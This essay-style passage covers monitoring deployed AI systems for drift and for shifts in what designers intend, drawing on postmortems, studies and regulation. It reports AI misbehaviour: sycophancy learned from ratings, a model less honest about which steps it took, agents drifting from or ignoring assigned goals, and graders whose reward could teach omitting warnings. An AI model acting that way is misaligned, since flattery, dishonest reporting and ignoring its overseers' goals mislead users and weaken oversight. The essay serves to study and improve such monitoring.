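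The monitoring failed at the review stage. The A/B tests relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so they were a poor check on its side effects. If the update cut negative ratings from, say, 20% to 15%, ADWIN would signal a change, but anyone who treated ratings as the measure of quality would see this as good news. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, but OpenAI had no rule that let them block a launch. OpenAI published no figures for the test sets or the ratings, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the favorable evidence was.

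Neither failure required a change in OpenAI's aims, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI also said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that it would now give this use more weight in its safety work. A test set written a year earlier would reflect neither the increase in this use nor the greater weight OpenAI now gave it.

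OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, try an extra test phase with volunteers, and treat behavior problems as grounds to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In September 2026, it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that, according to the company's head of safety systems, the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken. The decision fits the promise, but it is hard to say how much the promise influenced it because OpenAI was also dealing with a series of security incidents at the time.

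### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that made some responses from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. The earliest began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Users had been complaining since early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback.

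Misrouting is hard to detect from ratings when it affects few requests. If 5% of ratings are negative for normal answers and 10% for answers from the wrong servers, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall negative share by only 0.04 percentage points. It takes about 2.7 million ratings for that rise to equal three standard deviations. When 16% of requests are misrouted, about 6,700 ratings are enough.

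The average also hid how unevenly the fault affected users, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. As with the comments about the football club, a separate monitor for each type of server could have found the difference much sooner. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

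Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further changes, in March and April 2026, that users noticed and that Anthropic could not at first explain from its tests.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
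| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 | April 10 | Nothing wrong in code reviews or automated tests |
| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 | April 20 | No decline in several weeks of testing |

The tests had shown that lower reasoning effort made results worse. Anthropic thought the shorter waits were worth it, but its users disagreed. Most users kept the medium setting even after the company made the setting clearer, so they would have seemed content from a log of their choices. The choice of tests mattered most for the instruction to keep messages short. After the complaints, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

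A monitor can also track an agent's actions without ratings or a grader. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as opening or editing a file) and found that the agent had shifted from doing research first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. A monitor could record the share of edits in each session that the agent made without first reading the file, and run ADWIN on that share. An alarm would show that the agent's working habits had changed, but not that they had become worse, because some edits need no research.

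### The prime-number test of 2023

Test sets can mislead even when every question has one right answer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper tested the models on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 answered 97.6% of these questions correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

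All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have had a perfect score. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed and that neither version could tell primes from composites. In their terms, the original test measured behavior rather than capability. Companies regularly fine-tune their models, which can change how a model responds to a prompt without removing an ability.

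Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. The table shows the new overall scores. The split between primes and composites is accurate only if the original figures for primes still apply.

| GPT-4 version | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version did far better on the revised study's composites than on the critics' ones, probably because of how the numbers were chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a prime factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised study picked composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have such a factor. The March version could recognize easy cases like 16,450, so it had some ability that the critics'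 numbers could not reveal, although the critics were right that the original test could not measure it.

The revised figures still do not show that GPT-4 lost this ability. In March, it followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, it mostly ignored the instruction and gave answers of about four characters, nearly all of them "no". Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6%, so most of its lead over the June version came from writing out the steps. Tracking accuracy on primes and composites separately, as Wang and Abraham's four rates do for positive and negative cases, would have shown that the June version gave the same answer to almost every question.

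The distinction may matter little to a company whose product depends on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in behavior can break a working application just as a loss of capability can. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often the two versions gave different final answers to the same prompt. On another arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed. A company that rents a model can compute this rate without knowing the correct answers and use it to detect an unannounced update, but the rate doesn't show whether the update helped.

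### Agents that depart from an assigned goal

An agent may also move away from its assigned goal during a long task while the underlying model stays the same, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, so that money spent on one goal could not be spent on the other. The agent could buy and sell in each simulated quarter. News stories and emails pushed it toward the other goal without giving a direct order.

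The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no such pressure. Let φ_e be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal, and let φ_b be the same share in the baseline run. Then

drift = φ_b − φ_e,

or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that invests 80% correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

With a system prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its goal and ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case.

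In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit as a means to an end, then notice that the fund had reached its target and return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its investment decisions in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 steps. Agents failed more often by keeping stocks from the profit phase than by buying the wrong ones afterward, so a monitor that only checks new actions would miss much of this drift.

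To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift mostly became much weaker, so the length of the record alone does not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. They infer that agents tend to imitate the behavior already in the record, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

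Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a score based on what the agent holds at step t:

drift_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned holdings − misaligned holdings)/total budget.

An agent with its whole budget in the right stocks scores 0, one that splits its budget evenly between right and wrong stocks scores 0.5, and one with only the wrong stocks scores 1. Unlike the earlier cumulative score, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects itself.

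Every newer model showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure alone. Many did worse when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently in all the takeover tests. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered after a takeover. How much drift an agent inherits therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Both simulations had only two goals and a fairly clear right action at each step, which is seldom true of real work.

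### When the goal moves and the agent does not

In all of these tests, the researchers kept the goal fixed and the agent departed from it. Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would follow a changed goal. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched too.

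An agent that keeps seeking profit here behaves as it did before, but now fails because the target has changed. An outdated score will not show this. The table applies the holdings score to agents that have invested their whole budget in one kind of stock.

| Assigned goal | Goal built into the score | Agent holds high-profit stocks | Agent holds low-emission stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | 0 | 1 |
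| Low emissions | Profit | 0 | 1 |
| Low emissions | Low emissions | 1 | 0 |

If an agent's goal changes from profit to low emissions but the score still measures profit, an agent that follows the new instruction gets the worst possible score and one that ignores it gets a perfect score. A detector that uses only the scores cannot distinguish following a new goal from drifting away from an old one. Menon and colleagues used the outdated score in their experiment, but they counted a high value, normally a bad result, as success because they had changed the goal themselves.

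They also wrote the new goal into the system prompt, where a monitor could find it. The news site's policy team might change its mind without editing any prompt, and then the log might not record the change, as with the comment filter. An automatic correction system would have the same problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a separate agent that supervises others and steers them back when they drift from their overall goal. If the designers changed the goal without telling the supervisor, it might steer the other agents away from what the designers now want.

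### Graders that keep an old aim

A rubric can become outdated in the same way. Suppose the rubric for the news site's assistant fails any answer that adds information not found in the article. The policy team then decides that the assistant should add a warning when readers ask about an unproven treatment, as they do in 8% of questions. Until the engineers change the assistant, the grader still passes 95% of its answers.

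The engineers then change the assistant to include the warnings. The grader fails every answer that contains one, so the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 12.6%. After 10,000 stable answers, ADWIN would raise an alarm roughly 190 answers after the change. If the engineers respond by restoring the earlier version, they undo the team's decision. If they use the grader's scores as a reward in training, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up clicks, the assistant may learn to omit the warnings.

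### Graders that change without notice

The grader can also change while the assistant and the rubric stay the same. It may run on a language model that another company updates, and the 2023 comparison found that a service can behave very differently after three months under the same name. Anthropic reports that when it used two versions of its own model to re-examine the code changes that had caused the reasoning bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

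Suppose a similar update makes the news site's grader stricter, and the failure rate rises from 5% to 9%. A detector would correctly report that the scores have changed, but engineers who looked for a fault in the assistant would not find one. A change in the grader can also hide a real decline, which is harder to notice. If the assistant's true failure rate rises from 5% to 9% just as a new grader starts to miss four out of nine failures, the recorded rate stays at 5%.

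To check for this, the engineers can store 1,000 answers with their original verdicts and have the current grader judge them again from time to time. Since the answers are the same, the grader must have changed if it fails 90 of them instead of 50. The engineers could also keep using one fixed version of the grader for as long as the provider offers it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI maintained old versions for only a few months in 2023.

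The table shows what happens to three scores when one thing changes at a time. The test set contains questions of every relevant kind.

| What changes | Score on current use | Score on a fixed test set | Score on stored answers, graded again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets worse | Falls | Falls | Same |
| The assistant follows a new aim that the rubric penalizes | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Readers ask harder questions | Falls | Same | Same |
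| The grader becomes stricter | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| The team wants something new, but nobody acts on it | Same | Same | Same |

Engineers can tell from the scores whether the grader became stricter, the questions became harder, or the assistant changed. But the scores look the same whether the assistant has become worse or has correctly adopted a new aim. The engineers should restore the old version in the first case and rewrite the rubric in the second, so someone has to read the failed answers before they do either.

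## Ways to notice that the intended target has moved

When a score falls, it makes sense to read the failed answers. But if the policy team changes what it wants and nobody acts on the change, no score falls, and the comments that matter are among those that passed. Someone has to review those comments without waiting for an alarm.

The log can be the same whether or not Y\* has changed, so a useful check must include information from outside the log. That information can come only from people who know what the team now wants, or from something they have written or done because they want it.

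### An audit sample, step by step

An audit sample is a set of cases that people draw from actual use and judge afresh against the current statement of what they want. On the news site, it could work like this:

1. The policy team rereads its written rules, corrects anything it no longer agrees with, and dates the result.
2. An engineer draws comments at random from everything the filter handled that month.
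3. Judges decide whether each comment should be flagged under the current rules, without seeing the filter's prediction or the moderator's label. They also note which rule they relied on.
4. The engineer compares each judgment with the prediction and the recorded label.
5. The policy team reads the comments where they differ. It decides whether the moderator slipped, the judge slipped, the rule is unclear, or the moderators are applying a rule that the team has dropped.
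6. The site stores the comments with their judgments and repeats the process the next month.

The sample has to include comments that the filter and the moderators agreed on, because both chose "leave" for every miracle-cure comment. Reviewers who read only the 50 or so recorded errors in each 1,000 comments would never see one. A random sample of 100 comments should contain about eight miracle-cure comments.

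The audit also depends heavily on the first step. If the team decided at a meeting to ban miracle cures but did not update the written rules, judges who follow those rules will agree with the moderators, and the audit will miss the change. The surest remedy is for members of the policy team to judge some of the comments themselves. Doing so may also lead them to form new views, as grading did for participants in Shankar and colleagues' study.

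Collecting new judgments works best when the recorded labels are also judgments. To learn about refused applicants, the lender would still need to approve some of them at random, but its managers can ask whether repayment is still what they want to predict. They can also look for evidence that reflects their aim more directly than the recorded label does, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health records.

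### How many comments to read

Suppose the team's aim has changed on a share p of comments, and the judges never make mistakes. A random sample of n comments includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 3%, 99 comments give a 95% chance. In general, the number needed for a 95% chance is about 3/p.

Real judges sometimes disagree with moderators even when the aim has not changed. Suppose they do so on 5% of comments, and the new aim raises this to 8%. One disagreement now proves nothing, so the engineer has to test whether the rate has risen. Let p0 be the usual rate and p1 the new one. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the change, the sample size is approximately

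n = [(1.645 sqrt(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84 sqrt(p1(1 − p1)))/(p1 − p0)]².

This gives about 380 comments. The table shows how quickly the numbers grow when the change affects fewer comments.

| Share of comments on which the aim changed | Comments needed if judges never err (95% chance of seeing one) | Comments needed if 5% disagree anyway (80% chance of detecting the rise) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 65 |
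| 3% | 99 | 380 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300,000 |

Reviewing 380 comments at two minutes each takes nearly 13 hours. The required sample is the same size whether a site gets 1,000 comments a day or a million. But random auditing isn't feasible for a change that affects one comment in 1,000, because it would require 300,000 comments, more than the news site receives in nine months.

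The last column counts disagreements, but reading them can also show what they have in common. If three out of eight concern miracle cures and the judges cite the same rule each time, the team should ask the moderators about that rule, even without a significance test.

A second judge can also reduce the noise. Suppose the usual 5% disagreement comes entirely from independent slips by the judges, and a second judge rereads only the comments on which the first disagreed with the record. Both judges will then slip on the same comment only once in 400 comments. If two or more confirmed disagreements trigger an alarm, about 100 comments are enough to catch a 3% change four times out of five, and only about eight of them need a second reading. If the disagreements come from unclear rules or moderators' mistakes, the second judge will often agree with the first, and most of the noise will remain.

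The manager from the earlier example estimates a 10% chance in any month that the team has changed its mind. The audit gives her a reason to revise that estimate, which a drift detector does not. Suppose any such change would affect 3% of comments, and she treats 27 or more disagreements in a sample of 380 as an alarm. Her estimate should rise to about 65% after an alarm and fall to just under 3% without one.

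The engineers can also spread the work out by judging 13 comments a day. They record a 1 when their judgment differs from the moderator's label and a 0 when it matches, and ADWIN monitors the resulting stream. If they had done this for a year before the miracle-cure decision, ADWIN would detect the decision after about 180 more audited comments, or two weeks.

### The same comments under old and new rules

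An audit can show that the moderators' labels differ from what the team wants, but the difference may have several causes. When the moderators all started to flag miracle cures on the same morning, three explanations fitted the log equally well. The team can distinguish between these explanations by having judges apply both the old and the current rules to the same comments, and the old rules to similar comments from a year ago.

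| Explanation | Last year's comments, old rules | Recent comments, old rules | Recent comments, current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has banned miracle cures | Leave | Leave | Flag |
| Drug sellers now use the wording as a code | Leave | Flag | Flag |
| The moderators have misread a leaflet | Leave | Leave | Leave |

If a judge labels the same comment differently under the old and new rules, the rules have changed. If a judge applying the old rules now labels the same wording differently than before, something outside the site has changed. The second comparison works only if the judges know about the drug sellers' code. A judge who sees only the text will mark the sellers' comments "leave" under the old rules, and the team will wrongly conclude that its own rule caused the change or that the moderators are mistaken.

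Applying both sets of rules to the same comments also requires much less reading. Suppose a new rule would raise the share of flagged comments from 19% to 22%. Judges who applied the old rules to one random sample and the new rules to another would need about 2,200 comments in each to detect the rise with the same 5% and 80% standards as before. Careful judges who applied both sets of rules to the same comments would need only 99 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one where the answers differ.

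However, a judge who has just applied one rule may carry it over to the next. Waiting a week between the two rounds helps. Using different judges also helps, but it brings back some of the ordinary disagreement between judges that the comparison was meant to remove.

### Judges with old habits, and designers who disagree

Moderators are convenient judges because they know the site, but they have applied the old rules thousands of times. If they still apply those rules out of habit in half of their audit judgments, a change that affects 3% of comments raises the disagreement rate by only 1.5 percentage points, and the sample needed to detect it grows from 380 comments to about 1,400. If they do so in every judgment, the audit can't detect the change at any sample size.

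The team can test whether judges still follow the old rules by giving them 20 comments on which the old and current rules give opposite answers. A judge who still follows the old rules will get nearly all of them wrong. The test takes each judge 40 minutes, but it covers only changes the team knows it has made.

Judges can also change their standards over time while the rules stay the same. Auditors can detect this by having judges re-score some comments from earlier audits, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and comparing the two sets of verdicts. Stored answers can be used in the same way to detect a change in an automated grader.

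Sometimes the policy team disagrees about the target. Suppose two of its three members want to ban miracle cures and the third doesn't. If each comment goes to one member at random, about two thirds of the miracle-cure comments are labeled "flag", which looks like careless judging. Having all three independently judge the same 50 comments makes the split obvious, and the team can then settle it by a vote or by giving one person the final say.

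Setting the target by vote can make it unstable. If one of the two members who favor the ban leaves and the replacement sides with the third member, the majority reverses. Y\* has changed although nobody has changed their mind, so a change in the team's membership is a good reason to repeat the audit.

### Dated versions of the labeling guide

The easiest safeguard is to number and date each version of the guide that moderators follow, and to store the version number with every label. When version 4 replaces version 3, anyone reading the log can see the change without a statistical test. Engineers can also use the number to tell which labels in the training data may be out of date. If a text search can find the miracle-cure comments among 100,000 stored comments, moderators need to relabel only about 8,000, which takes about 270 hours instead of more than 3,300 for the whole collection.

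Many edits only make the wording clearer and leave the target unchanged. The editors can show that an edit changed the target by attaching a few example comments whose answer is now different. If they can't find any, the edit probably changed only the wording. The same examples can serve as the 20 test comments for judges.

Version numbers reveal a change in the rules only if someone has written it down. They would not have helped during the three months when the team had decided to ban miracle cures but had not told the moderators. They also show which guide a moderator was supposed to use, which may not be the one the moderator followed. A moderator who has not read version 4 will still produce labels marked "version 4", and an engineer who trusts those labels will train the filter on the old rule.

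### Reviews triggered by events

The intended target sometimes changes after a public event. A team can list the kinds of events that should make it reread its rules, such as a new law, a court ruling, a revised professional definition, a new group of users or a new use for the product. Someone then has to watch for these events.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is a current example. It amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to generate this material, as well as other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

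The EU published the regulation on July 24, 2026, and the ban applies from December 2. Suppose an image service's filter blocks realistic nude pictures of celebrities made without consent, but not those of private individuals. From December 2, the filter will need to block both. Users' requests need not change that day, and neither need the labels from reviewers who follow the old guide, so a drift detector might not raise an alert. A lawyer who read the regulation when it was published would have had more than four months to get the guide changed.

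A review also has to examine what the regulation covers, not just note that it exists. Its explanatory text excludes cartoonish depictions and edits such as brighter contrast in an existing intimate picture, but not edits that expose more of the body. A labeling guide would need rules and examples for each distinction. Reviewers would also need information from outside the picture, because they cannot see whether the person consented.

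A review of this kind may take a few people a day, and many reviews will not change the rules. Its main weakness is that some aims change without any event on the list. For example, the use of ChatGPT for personal advice grew gradually. A scheduled review, say every six months, covers some of these cases, but with a longer delay.

### Complaints, overrides and incident reports

Complaints and overrides can reach the team sooner than the next audit, but they are weak evidence of what the team wants, for the reasons given earlier. They are also more likely to reveal that the team has become stricter than that it has become more lenient. Comments that a stricter team no longer wants are public, so any reader can object to them. But when the team becomes more lenient, the filter keeps removing comments that the team would now allow, and only their authors are likely to notice.

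Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' views on such signals for NIST, the US standards agency. One participant expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. Others pointed out that organizations have little incentive to report incidents and that incident monitoring currently depends heavily on news coverage. Public incident databases also use different criteria, so a rise in one database's count may reflect its rules for inclusion.

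These signals are still useful for rare cases. If a change of aim affects one comment in 1,000, a random sample of 380 has only a 32% chance of including at least one of them, but the team may learn of the problem from a single serious complaint. The team can then search for 20 similar comments and judge them under the current rules, which takes about 40 minutes. This helps show whether the complaint concerns one mistake or a whole class of comments the team has never considered.

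Someone also needs the authority to act on each signal. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who can act on a finding, and one said it was unclear what the plan is when a monitor detects an anomaly.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and their coauthors worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and their March 2026 study is also known as NIST AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting of NIST's AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, although the study also gives a total of more than 250.) They sorted notes from the workshops and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories of monitoring:

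| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its output is of high quality |
| Security | Whether the system is safe from attacks and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules |
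| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing |

Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and declining performance as a barrier under functionality. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They lacked good data with correct answers to compare the model's outputs with, and they wanted performance baselines with thresholds that would trigger a review. These difficulties all concern measuring a system against a standard that people already agree on.

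The study remarks that, for functionality, practitioners seem less concerned with which targets to monitor than with how to monitor them. "Target" here means a quantity such as accuracy, so the remark is not directly about the intended target. But people who consider the choice of quantity settled have little reason to ask whether it still matches their aim. The definition of functionality includes the words "as intended", but the study's lists of gaps and barriers don't include a change in what the designers intend.

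This is only suggestive evidence that practitioners overlook such changes, because nobody recorded the workshops, the quotations are near-verbatim notes, and the organizers did not ask directly about changes of aim. Some participants said that it is often unclear what to monitor. They also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, and the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. A team that watches the error stream because it is already in the log is a fair example of the streetlight effect.

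For compliance, by contrast, Rao and colleagues found more concern about what to monitor for than about how to monitor. This may be because outside bodies write compliance rules and keep changing them, so compliance staff cannot easily forget that the target moves.

Participants did not agree on how often to monitor, and some asked whether to do it on a fixed schedule, in response to events, or both. A site that audits 380 comments every month and also reviews its rules after each new law does both. If it audits only once a year, a change in the intended target will go unexamined for six months on average.

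### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Providers must collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements (RGPD, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*). The law firm CMS explains that the purpose is to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that smaller companies are not exempt.

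The 2026 regulation still requires a written monitoring plan but drops the earlier plan for a compulsory template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The main requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including some biometric systems, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 is not among the postponed provisions, but the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check are, so the monitoring duty has little practical content before those dates. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists the monitoring requirement as in a grace period.

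Article 72 requires the provider to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, but not to reconsider whether the stated purpose is still the right one. The European Union leaves that purpose to the provider. Its explanation of what makes an AI system a safety component, for instance, refers to the intended purpose "as determined by the provider". A provider can meet the duty to monitor even if its documents describe an aim that its staff have abandoned.

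The US rules for medical devices are less definite. Draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is nonbinding and marked "not for implementation". HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to identify and respond to changes in performance. MedTech Dive reports that the director of the agency's device center said staff were still considering comments on the draft. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list". The recommendation concerns performance, so a manufacturer could follow it without reviewing the device's purpose.

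A second US instrument, the predetermined change control plan, covers changes that a manufacturer makes deliberately. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application and can later make them without a new application if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's final guidance on these plans, published in August 2025, is also nonbinding (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to specify and validate the changes in advance, then carry them out exactly as planned. This suits a model that will need retraining on new patients. It helps less when doctors unexpectedly redefine the disease, because the manufacturer could not have described that change in its application.

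A sepsis model whose labels still follow the 1991 definition could look sound under either the EU or the US approach to monitoring. A manufacturer that already has a monitoring plan could add a dated review of the model's purpose at little extra cost. In that review, doctors would judge a sample of recent patients under the current definition.
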